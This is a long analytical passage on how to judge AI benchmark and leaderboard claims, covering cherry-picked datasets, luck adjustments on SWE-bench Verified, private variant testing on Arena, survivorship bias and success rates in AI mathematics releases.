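For agents, pooling works best when a judge has results from many different benchmarks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used a related model to analyse almost 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks. They measured how reliably a ranking of models would hold up on new tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. They projected a reliability of 0.44 for a ranking from one benchmark and 0.75 for one that spread the same number of tasks across all nine. Adding unlimited tasks to a single benchmark would have raised its reliability by at most about 0.1, because the models' order also depended on the scaffold. A small lead on nine varied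 benchmarks can therefore be better evidence that a model is the best than a large lead on one.

Pooling can hide a real speciality, though. If an agent is excellent at coding and mediocre at reading images, averaging the two understates its coding ability. A buyer who only needs code should pool only the coding benchmarks.

### Choosing datasets that suit the method

If the developer reports only its wins, pooling moves the headline result towards an average that is also too high. The other corrections fail too, because Bonferroni's method needs the number of comparisons and the other two need every p-value. For example, a p-value of 0.004 passes Bonferroni's test with 12 comparisons but not with 13.

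Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the choice of datasets can improve a method's apparent ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods on 13 standard datasets, then looked for the selection that made each method look best. Papers that introduce new methods typically use three to six datasets. With three datasets chosen to favor it, 54% of the methods could rank first and 92% could rank in the top three. With four, the shares were 46% and 77%. With six, 77% could still rank in the top three.

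One of the methods, TCN, could be presented as the best by choosing as many as six datasets, although its rank on individual datasets ranged from first to thirteenth. These percentages describe what a determined researcher could do, not how often researchers do it. A stricter p-value threshold isn't enough to correct for this, because if a method is really better on four datasets and worse on the other nine, its four wins could pass any of the corrections above.

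Even a bad method can look good if there are enough datasets to choose from. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a paper about a widely used collection of datasets, introduced a deliberately silly way to compare two series by deleting the first quarter of each and measuring the distance between the rest. The paper presented a selection of twenty datasets on which this method beat the ordinary distance measure, but evaluating it on the whole archive confirmed that it was a bad idea.

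Researchers can also choose among comparisons without running more than one. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey analysis that found very attractive parents had more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The researcher had compared the top category of a five-point attractiveness scale with the other four, in one wave of the survey. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 comparisons that would have seemed equally natural, which lowers Bonferroni's limit to 0.0025. A developer who compares an agent with experts similarly chooses which experts to recruit, how long to give them, and whether to score speed or quality. Unless the developer made those choices before seeing the data, the alternatives belong in the count of comparisons.

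### Different models for different benchmarks

A developer can report every benchmark and still cherry-pick by using a different version of its model for each. Meta released its Llama 4 family of language models in April 2025. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as telling the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks.

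LeCun was leaving to start his own company and was critical of Meta's AI work generally, so he wasn't a neutral witness. But he was a senior insider admitting something that embarrassed his employer, which makes his account fairly credible. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) treats it as an admission of manipulation. His quoted remarks don't show how large the effect was.

Suppose one version of a model scores 70% on coding and 50% on mathematics, and another scores the reverse. A table with the better score for each subject shows 70% twice, but neither version achieves both. Luck can also inflate each entry, because it is the best of several tries. A reader should therefore check that every score in a table comes from one named version with the same settings.

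### Listing the benchmarks that are missing

A judge who can't learn everything a developer left out can still work out the minimum number of benchmarks it omitted. The developer's previous announcement shows which benchmarks it knew about and was willing to report, and its rivals' current announcements show which ones the industry considers important. Any benchmark that appears in those announcements but not in the new one may have been left out because the result was poor.

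Suppose a developer reports its agent's results on eight benchmarks, and the agent comes first on seven. The developer's last announcement included three other benchmarks, and its rivals now report four more, so the full list has 15. If the agent would have lost on all seven missing benchmarks, it leads on seven of 15, or 47%, rather than seven of eight, or 88%. If it would have won them all, it leads on 14 of 15. Independent testers have often run some of the missing benchmarks, and each result they publish narrows that range.

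Developers also drop benchmarks for good reasons, such as when every leading model scores close to 100% or somebody has found errors in the answer key. In those cases, rivals will usually have dropped the benchmark too. It's more suspicious if a developer omits a test that it reported six months ago and that all its competitors still use.

The list also gives a minimum number of comparisons to use in Bonferroni's method. The true number may be higher, because a list compiled from announcements can't include private tests or benchmarks that nobody has reported. With 15 comparisons the significance threshold is 0.0033, so a win with a p-value of 0.001 stays significant and one with 0.004 doesn't. Dividing 0.05 by a win's p-value gives the largest number of comparisons at which it stays significant, which is 50 for a p-value of 0.001. The reader can then judge whether the developer could plausibly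 have made more than that. Developers could remove the uncertainty about the number of comparisons by preregistering their benchmarks.

### Do publicised benchmarks flatter AI models?

If AI companies widely tuned their models for the benchmarks they advertise, the models should do better on those benchmarks than on others. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). The researchers worked at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind funded the study. Their statistical model puts AI models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, which let them compare models that had taken different tests.

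They counted a benchmark as publicised if any of eight AI companies had ever reported a score on it. To keep the difficulty similar, they compared only benchmarks from 2024 or later, nine publicised and ten not. They estimated each AI model's ability separately from each group, with one benchmark included in both groups to link the scales, and repeated the analysis with different linking benchmarks.

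The AI models appeared slightly more capable on the publicised benchmarks, by an average of 0.12 units. That gap equals two to three months of progress for the leading models, which were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced a gap that large. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on the linking benchmark, so the test found no statistically significant sign that companies were gaming benchmarks.

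However, with only nineteen benchmarks, it would have missed a fairly large effect. The average p-value implies that the gap would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach significance.

The design also obscures differences between companies. A benchmark that only one company had reported counted as publicised for all of them, so if one company tuned its models heavily and the others didn't, the average would hide most of the effect. LeCun's account of Llama 4 could be entirely accurate and barely change the result. Ho and colleagues also left out the many scaffolds that developers have built specially for SWE-bench Verified, because such narrowly tuned systems would have distorted their estimates of general ability. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the test provides little evidence about tuned agents. The result is a decent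 reason not to assume that every company's advertised scores are wildly inflated, but it is only weak evidence about any particular announcement.

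## Reading a leaderboard score

A leaderboard ranks AI systems from many developers by their scores on one test. The winner's curse affects these rankings too, so the top score is probably a little too high even if every developer entered only one version. The winning developer may also have tried dozens of versions in private and entered the best, which raises the score further. Outsiders can use the results on each task to estimate how much luck affected a public ranking, but those results don't show private trials, which usually only the developer and the organiser know about.

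### Luck in a public ranking

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much luck adds to the top scores, or "state of the art" (SOTA), on 14 benchmarks. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from Python projects. On 27 February 2026, the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, each combining a model with a scaffold, and two tied for first place at 79.2%.

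The expected-maximum formula from backtesting would lower this score far too much. A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of 173 equally good entries with independent errors would score about 4.9 points too high. But many of the 173 entries were too weak to win by luck, and the strongest probably had correlated errors, since three of the top seven used the same model, Claude Opus 4.5.

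Xu and colleagues instead use a bootstrap, which imitates a fresh sample by redrawing from existing data. Ideally, someone would run all 173 entries on many new sets of 500 tasks and see how far each winner's score exceeded its true success rate. The bootstrap gets an approximate answer from the results on the original 500:

1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and keep every entry's result on each drawn task.
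2. Rank the entries on this draw, and note how much higher the winner scored on the draw than on the full 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck has less effect on a score from 500 tasks than on one from 268.

The adjustment for first place is 1.12 points. Because two entries tied for first, Xu and colleagues average the adjustments for first and second place. The average is 0.90 points, which lowers both entries to 78.3%. They calculate an adjustment for every other position in the same way.

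An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, but its resamples would reproduce the gaps between observed scores as if they were entirely real, when some of the gap between two similar entries is luck. A smaller draw is noisier, so similar entries swap places about as often as they would on new tasks, while a much better entry stays ahead. In simulations with known true abilities, luck added 1.41 points to the winner's score. The ordinary bootstrap left 0.46 points of that uncorrected, and the smaller draws left 0.21.

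The size of the draw is a judgment call, and Xu and colleagues fixed it in advance at N^0.9 for a benchmark with N tasks. Much smaller draws would have raised the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified from 1.12 points to as much as 1.91, so their published figure is at the low end.

### How firmly the leaders hold their places

The order could easily have been different. In the same draws, the two leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third entry, which had scored 78.8%, came first 26% of the time. For each entry, Xu and colleagues also report a rank interval, the range of positions that covers the middle 80% of its results. Both leaders' intervals run from first to sixth.

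They then group entries into tiers, starting from the top and adding entries to a tier as long as all the intervals in it share at least one position. Without that condition, a chain of overlapping intervals could join entries that are clearly far apart. On SWE-bench Verified, 13 of the 173 entries are in the top tier.

The top tier's size of 13 entries is less certain than the adjustment of about one point. With 95% intervals, the tier grows to 24 entries. It shrinks to four if the bootstrap accounts for the 500 tasks coming from only 12 software projects, since an entry that suits one project may do well on all of its tasks. The adjustment for first place hardly changes in that case, at 1.16 points.

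In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, typically by 0.8 points. A single increase of that size is weak evidence that the new leader is better than the old one, but several in a row can add up to a real improvement.

Luck matters much more on some benchmarks than on others:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | After adjustment | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
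| WildBench (user requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustments for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench to 3.86 on LiveBench's instruction-following test. The two largest were on the tests with only 50 tasks, but the number of tasks isn't the only factor. Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom have the same number of tasks and entries, yet the Retail adjustment is twelve times as large because the Telecom leader was well ahead of its rivals and close to a perfect score.

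When the leaders are about equally good, halving the effect of luck takes four times as many tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 tasks to keep the winner's expected error to one point, and about 2,500 to keep it to half a point.

### How well the adjustment works

Xu and colleagues prove that their method removes the main part of the bias if the entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability, with clear gaps between the groups. Real entries don't fall into such groups, so the practical tests are more informative. In one test, they split each benchmark's tasks into two random halves, picked the winner on one half, and scored the same entries on the unused half. They did this 200 times per benchmark. Across the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the winner's score fell from 2.38 points to 0.73 after the adjustment. These errors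 are larger than for a complete benchmark because each ranking used only half the tasks.

The method did best on large benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the winner's error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test it fell from 7.8 to 3.2, which is still large. On Tau2 Airline the adjustment was about 1.6 points too large. The method can also lower a clear winner's score too much. In a simulation of two entries whose true success rates differed by 10 points, luck added less than 0.01 points to the winner's score, but the method subtracted 0.18.

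An adjustment that is right on average can be wrong for a particular winner. In the simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment reduced the typical (root-mean-square) error in the winner's score only from 1.97 points to 1.55. So 78.3% is a better estimate for the two leaders than 79.2%, but either leader's true rate could easily be a point or two higher or lower.

### Broken tasks and remembered answers

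The adjustment corrects only for luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Xu and colleagues list contamination, selective reporting and developers' adaptation to the test among the errors it does not correct. On SWE-bench Verified, some of these may be much larger than 0.9 points.

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and gave up on it four days before the date of Xu and colleagues' data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, most often tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so an agent that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%.

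The company also found that every leading model it checked could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail that the hidden tests required and that came from the project's later release notes. If memory explains most of those 31 successes, it raised the model's score by up to six points.

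OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken. The best models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that solved only the sound tasks could score no more than about 70%, so the best models must have passed some broken ones, perhaps because the tests were too lenient or because the models remembered or guessed unstated requirements.

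SWE-bench Verified scores are therefore no longer a good guide to what the strongest coding agents can do, with or without an adjustment for luck. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, organisers would publish what reviewers checked and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced its findings without saying which tasks were broken. Other people therefore can't recalculate the old scores with those tasks removed.

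### Private testing on Arena

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which an AI model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b). On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. Most votes are on single answers, not long agent tasks, but private selection works the same way on any leaderboard where developers can see scores before deciding what to release.

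*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and found that some developers had tested several unreleased variants under anonymous names and published only the score of the one they chose. By the researchers' count, Google tested 10 private variants between January and March 2025, and Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, tested 27. Meta tested another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

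"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured how much private testing could raise a score by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, each with an interval of roughly 20 points either side. Four other models ranked between them.

Arena, which gave the lower score as 1054, replied that the intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, but the objection still holds because a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. If these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and picking the higher-scoring of two identical copies gains about 6 points on average.

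The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### Eleven points or a hundred?

Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer who tests many variants and publishes the best. In the revised version of their paper, a summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These can't both be right, because under the same assumptions, testing more variants can't reduce the expected gain. The 100 may be left over from an earlier version. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned note that appears to be part of Arena's response, attributes a 100-point gain from 20 variants to the researchers.

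Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. Arena estimated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points. New votes after release would reduce the gain towards zero.

The expected-maximum formula supports Arena's estimate. If there are no ties, a score based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points, which is 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good variants is expected to be 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. Ties reduce the noise, so if a third of the votes were ties that counted as half a win for each model, the expected error would be about 12 points.

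The gain is larger with fewer votes. Arena now requires at least 1,000 votes for a private test. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is 11 points, so the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. A 22-point lead could easily move a model up several places, but it means winning only 53% of votes, a difference in quality that buyers would barely notice.

Most of the disagreement is about whether the variants are equally good. A 50-point gain from 20 variants implies their scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times what voting noise alone would produce with 3,000 votes each. So most of the simulated gain comes from choosing a variant that is actually better at winning votes. Arena's 11-point figure is the gain from luck alone. The Aya-Vision-32B experiment suggests that real differences between a developer's variants can be large, but it covers only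 one pair of variants.

Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is mostly right for a buyer who gets that same model, since the improvement is real. But the rankings can still mislead people about how developers compare. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a generally weaker family of models outranks a stronger one because the weaker family's developer tested several variants and the other developer submitted only one.

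The improvement may also be limited to what Arena's voters like. The researchers trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena answered that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with real voters. That is fair, but training on the kinds of requests a test uses would probably help with human voters too.

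Arena disputed other parts of the paper as well:

- It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle. But it also promised to say explicitly in future that developers may test several variants, which suggests that this hadn't been clear.
- It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.
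- It said that open models accounted for 40.9% on its leaderboard, not 8.8%, because the researchers had left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but which aren't fully open source. The revised paper reports the two groups' shares of Arena's data separately, as 29.7% and 8.9%, which together come close to Arena's figure.
- It said it shows visitors the best models more often to give them a better experience, whichever company made them.

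### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because the model seemed no better to them than lower-ranked models. The version ranked on Arena was different from the one Meta had released.

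Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement of 8 April. The entry's full name was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised version optimised for human preference. Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves, added the public version to the leaderboard, and said it was changing its rules.

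Discounting this score for luck would not have corrected it, because the experimental version that Meta entered was different from the Maverick that people could download. The experimental version may have fully deserved second place. We can't tell from the 27 private variants or LeCun's later account of the release how Meta chose the version it entered, but a buyer had good reason to ignore the ranking until Arena had scored the public version.

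### What Arena still permits

Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, would make a repeat harder. Arena lists only publicly available models. A developer can get a score shortly before release, but it must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and it must release it within two weeks. If Arena finds that the released model is different, it removes the entry until it has tested the right one. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test.

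Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously, with no fixed limit. Arena sends them the results privately, along with conversation data, and they can withdraw a variant before its test ends. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the number or scores of rejected variants, so a reader still can't tell whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. They asked Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on private testing, such as three variants at a time. Arena's policy includes neither. They also asked Arena to sample models more fairly for contests, to treat open and proprietary models equally when retiring them, and to list all retired models, since many had been removed without notice. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It still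 shows new and leading models more often, but says it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores.

Arena's main protection against luck is to mark a privately tested model's score as preliminary until it has collected "enough" fresh votes. In 2025 it planned to require 2,000, and only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The current rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough. The number matters if Arena keeps the old votes in the calculation. After 3,000 lucky votes and 2,000 fresh ones, 60% of the original bias would remain, so an 11-point gain would shrink only to about 7 points.

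Arena also has a commercial interest in private testing. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service has reached $100 million in annualised revenue and that every major AI lab uses the leaderboard. This gives Arena a reason not to restrict how often customers test, though it isn't evidence that Arena alters scores for them.

### Using one test set again and again

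Developers can also use each leaderboard score to decide what to change before submitting again. This can inflate scores more than picking the best of several entries. Suppose someone submits 100 sets of random answers to a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. The best set will score about 56%. But if the person reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote on each question, the combined answers will score about 64%. On new questions they would still be right only half the time.

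*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a defence for machine-learning competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. In the example, most of the 100 random sets would produce no new score, so the person couldn't tell which ones to reverse. An honest competitor would still see any real improvement larger than the margin.

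In practice, repeated submissions have often done less harm than this example suggests. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, shows competitors their scores on one part of the test data and bases the final ranking on a hidden part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Most competitors were presumably trying to build better models, and changes that helped on the visible data usually helped on the hidden data too.

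That history suggests that heavy use doesn't necessarily make a test worthless. But it is only partly reassuring about agent benchmarks, because Kaggle competitors couldn't see the test answers. The tasks and solutions in SWE-bench Verified are public, and models have learned some of them during training.

### A procedure for reading any leaderboard

1. **Check that the test is still sound.** Search for audits of the benchmark and statements from the people who made it. If many of its tasks are broken or models have memorised the answers, don't use small differences between scores, however precise they look.

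2. **Identify the entry.** Check that its version, scaffold and settings match the product on sale. If they don't, the score is at best weak evidence about the product.

3. **Calculate the noise.** For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For n Arena votes it is about 347/√n points. If the organiser doesn't publish rank intervals, treat entries within about two standard errors of the leader as tied. This assumes that their errors have a correlation of about 0.5, so entries with less in common need a wider margin.

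4. **Adjust the top score for luck.** Use a published adjustment if there is one. Otherwise, one point is a reasonable guess for a benchmark of 500 tasks with several close rivals, and three or four points for one with 50 tasks. A leader that is far ahead needs almost no adjustment.

5. **Ask about private variants.** If the developer could test in private and doesn't say how many variants it tried, assume at least ten, which adds about 1.5 standard errors if they were equally good and their errors independent. Don't add this to the full adjustment for the public ranking, because that takes off too much. If ten developers each enter the best of ten equal variants, the winner is the best of 100 and is 2.5 standard errors too high, not 3.1.

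6. **Look again later.** If the leaderboard collects new votes or adds new tasks, a score that holds up after release is better evidence than the one in the announcement.

7. **Choose within the top group on other grounds.** When the leaders are effectively tied, price, speed and a short trial are better reasons to pick one than its rank.

Better reporting makes most of these steps quick. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) tested seven models on 100 coding tasks written by working engineers, running each model five times on the same platform and keeping 76 tasks private to limit contamination. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a gap that Pigott says isn't statistically significant. Pigott chose tasks that were hard for leading models, so both would probably score higher on ordinary work. A company choosing between the two would do better to compare their prices or try both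 on its own code than to rely on the 3.6-point gap.

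## Counting the failures that disappeared

A leaderboard lists the losers along with the winner, but most other evidence about agents leaves out failures because companies seldom write about trials they cancelled or products they withdrew. The agents that remain visible therefore look better than the whole group was. This error is called survivorship bias, and researchers have measured it many times in investment funds.

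### Funds that closed

When a mutual fund does badly, the company that runs it often closes it or merges it into a better one, and the bad record drops out of lists of current funds. Anyone who averages the past returns of today's funds therefore leaves out many of the worst performers.

*Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (Elton, Gruber and Blake, 1996) avoided this by following every fund that existed at the end of 1976. If a fund merged, the study used the merger terms to work out what its investors got. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, 1997) reports that the study found a bias of between zero and two percentage points a year, and cites estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points from other researchers. The investment firm Dimensional found a similar gap for US stock funds from 1991 to 2020. Its *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* reports that the median surviving fund trailed its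 benchmark, after allowing for risk, by 0.84% a year, while the median of all funds trailed by 1.44%.

The bias usually grows with the length of the record. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in a later paper also titled *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, estimated it at 0.07 percentage points a year in one-year samples and 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years. Their explanation is that companies tend to close a fund after several bad years rather than one, so a single year's list of funds is nearly complete.

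They also found that looking only at surviving funds weakens the evidence that good and bad performance persist. Funds that kept doing badly have closed, so the early losers still on the list are mostly the ones that recovered. Similarly, a company that studies only the agent projects it still runs could wrongly conclude that a bad first month means little, because it cancelled the projects that started badly and never improved.

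### Records that begin with a success

Hedge funds choose whether to report to the databases that track them. A fund that joins after two good years can often add those years to its record, which is called backfilling. A fund with two bad years has less reason to join, so the database contains too many good early returns, even if it never deletes a fund. Researchers can remove most of this bias by ignoring returns from before each fund joined.

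Incubation has a similar effect. A company starts several small funds privately and later opens some of them to the public with their records attached. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% a year after adjusting for risk, and that they attracted more money when they opened. The lead disappeared after they opened. Leaving out young funds removed the bias from the data, and so did ignoring returns from before a fund had a ticker (the code that identifies it to investors), but leaving out small funds did not.

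Evans told the University of Virginia's Darden business school about a firm that incubated roughly a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, and its public record was mediocre. The best of twelve equally good funds will on average finish 1.63 standard deviations above the group's average, so a firm that starts a dozen can expect chance alone to give one of them a record it can advertise.

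However, Shirley and Stark (2016) found in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?* that many of the funds companies released had done badly in incubation, and that these tended to be in categories that attract a lot of money. Software companies have the same incentive to release a weak agent when that type of agent is fashionable, so a launch by itself is weak evidence that the private trials went well.

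### What a missing tenth does to an average

Suppose a group's results follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The worst tenth fall below −1.28 and average −1.755. Since the whole group averages zero, the other nine-tenths must average 0.1 × 1.755 / 0.9 = 0.195. Losing the worst tenth therefore raises the average by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

For any missing share q, the increase is φ(z)/(1 − q), where z is the cut-off and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. The last column of the table applies this formula to imaginary customers whose agents succeed at 40% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across customers.

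| Worst share missing | Increase in standard deviations | Average success rate among those left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.195 | 43% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 52% |
| 90% | 1.755 | 66% |
| 99% | 2.67 | 80% |

A survey that misses the unhappiest tenth of customers is still fairly accurate, but a page of customer stories gives an inaccurate picture if the developer picked the best one in a hundred. Fund databases are closer to the survey, which is why they overstate returns by about one percentage point a year.

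A new customer's prospects depend on why customers' results differ, which the table doesn't show. If they differ only by luck, a new customer should expect 40%, however impressive the published stories are. If they differ because some companies have simpler work or tidier data, a new customer that resembles the successful ones can expect to do better than 40%.

### Where failed agents go

An abandoned pilot is the closest match to a closed fund. For example, a company announces that it will try an agent in its call centre, and a year later nobody mentions it. The original announcement usually stays online. Public bodies often publish their contracts, so outsiders can check whether they renewed. Outsiders can also compare archived copies of the developer's website to see which customers' names have been removed.

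Withdrawn products leave more traces, such as shutdown notices, old price lists and help pages. But a withdrawal isn't always a failure. Companies close funds for reasons unrelated to performance, and developers retire agents that worked well because they have something better to sell. Treating every missing product as a failure makes the estimate too low.

Unpublished internal trials, like the private variants that developers test on Arena, correspond to incubated funds. They leave the fewest traces, and an outsider may learn of them only from a system card, a former employee or a later paper. They can also make an agent look better than it is, even when nobody picks out the best results. *Star Creation*, a law article on incubation, points out that some companies subsidise their trial funds and end the subsidy when the public buys in. An agent in an internal trial may likewise have its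 own engineers on hand and a computing budget that no customer would pay for.

Users who post only their striking results are doing something like backfilling, since they decide whether to report after they know the outcome. Failures turn up in support forums and issue trackers, but people who complain aren't typical users either. Averaging the two kinds of report doesn't give a success rate, and only the developer's usage logs cover all users.

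### Making the list before the results

Elton and colleagues' method works for agents too. To estimate how often agent pilots succeed, someone could list every pilot announced in the first three months of a year, write down what would count as success, and look up each one a year later. If a developer has renamed an agent or merged it into another product, they should keep tracking it, just as the researchers tracked merged funds. Pilots with no later news should count as unknown until somebody asks about them.

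Evans's date filters also apply to pilots. A judge should ignore results from before a pilot's announcement, because the company may have announced the pilot only after it went well. Contract notices are a better source for the list than press releases, since a public body normally publishes them before anyone knows how the work will turn out. Neither source covers pilots that companies never announced.

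### Proofs that anyone can check

In AI mathematics, outsiders can check the successes completely but often know nothing about the failures. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released a model's results on ten open problems on 1 August 2026, all with Lean proofs. Unreported failures don't cast doubt on a proved theorem, but without a count of them, readers can't estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

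The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from unnamed "inside sources" that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten, a success rate of 2%. That could be true, but it is too poorly sourced to base an estimate on.

On 21 September, OpenAI's Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence announced that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Eight days later, after hearing from over 600 mathematicians, the group published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which asks any lab that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve.

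### Google DeepMind's 700 Erdős problems

Google DeepMind had already reported in January how many problems its system tried. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran their system on 700 conjectures marked "open" in Bloom's database of Erdős problems. An AI checker discarded most of the attempted proofs, and human experts judged the rest. The researchers say they addressed 13 problems. For eight of these, the system found an existing solution in the literature, and for the other five it produced an apparently new solution by itself.

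The headline ratio of 13 in 700 is 1.9%, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, warns that this isn't a rate of successful proofs, because it includes solutions the system looked up. Counting only the five new solutions, the rate is 0.7%. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives four new solutions, which would make it 0.6%. A correct proof that the AI checker rejected would count as a failure here, so the system may have solved slightly more problems than the experts saw.

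The count of 700 is also uncertain. Sawhney and Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" in this database roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and didn't find one. Erdős problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. But even if 100 of the 700 had old solutions, the rate of new solutions would rise only from 0.7% to 0.8%. The rate here depends far more on what counts as a success than on the exact number of problems.

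### What OpenAI disclosed in October

OpenAI did state how many problems it had tried when it released its next results on 6 October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* refers readers to statistics in the accompanying repository, and The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempted problems. The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results.

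Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9.3%, but not every set is a full solution. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) broke the results down in *On mass-produced math* four days after the release. Their percentages give several possible success rates.

| What counts as a success | Approximate number | Share of 4,000 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Any published set of results | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution or a special case | 335 | 8.4% |
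| A full solution | 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9% |

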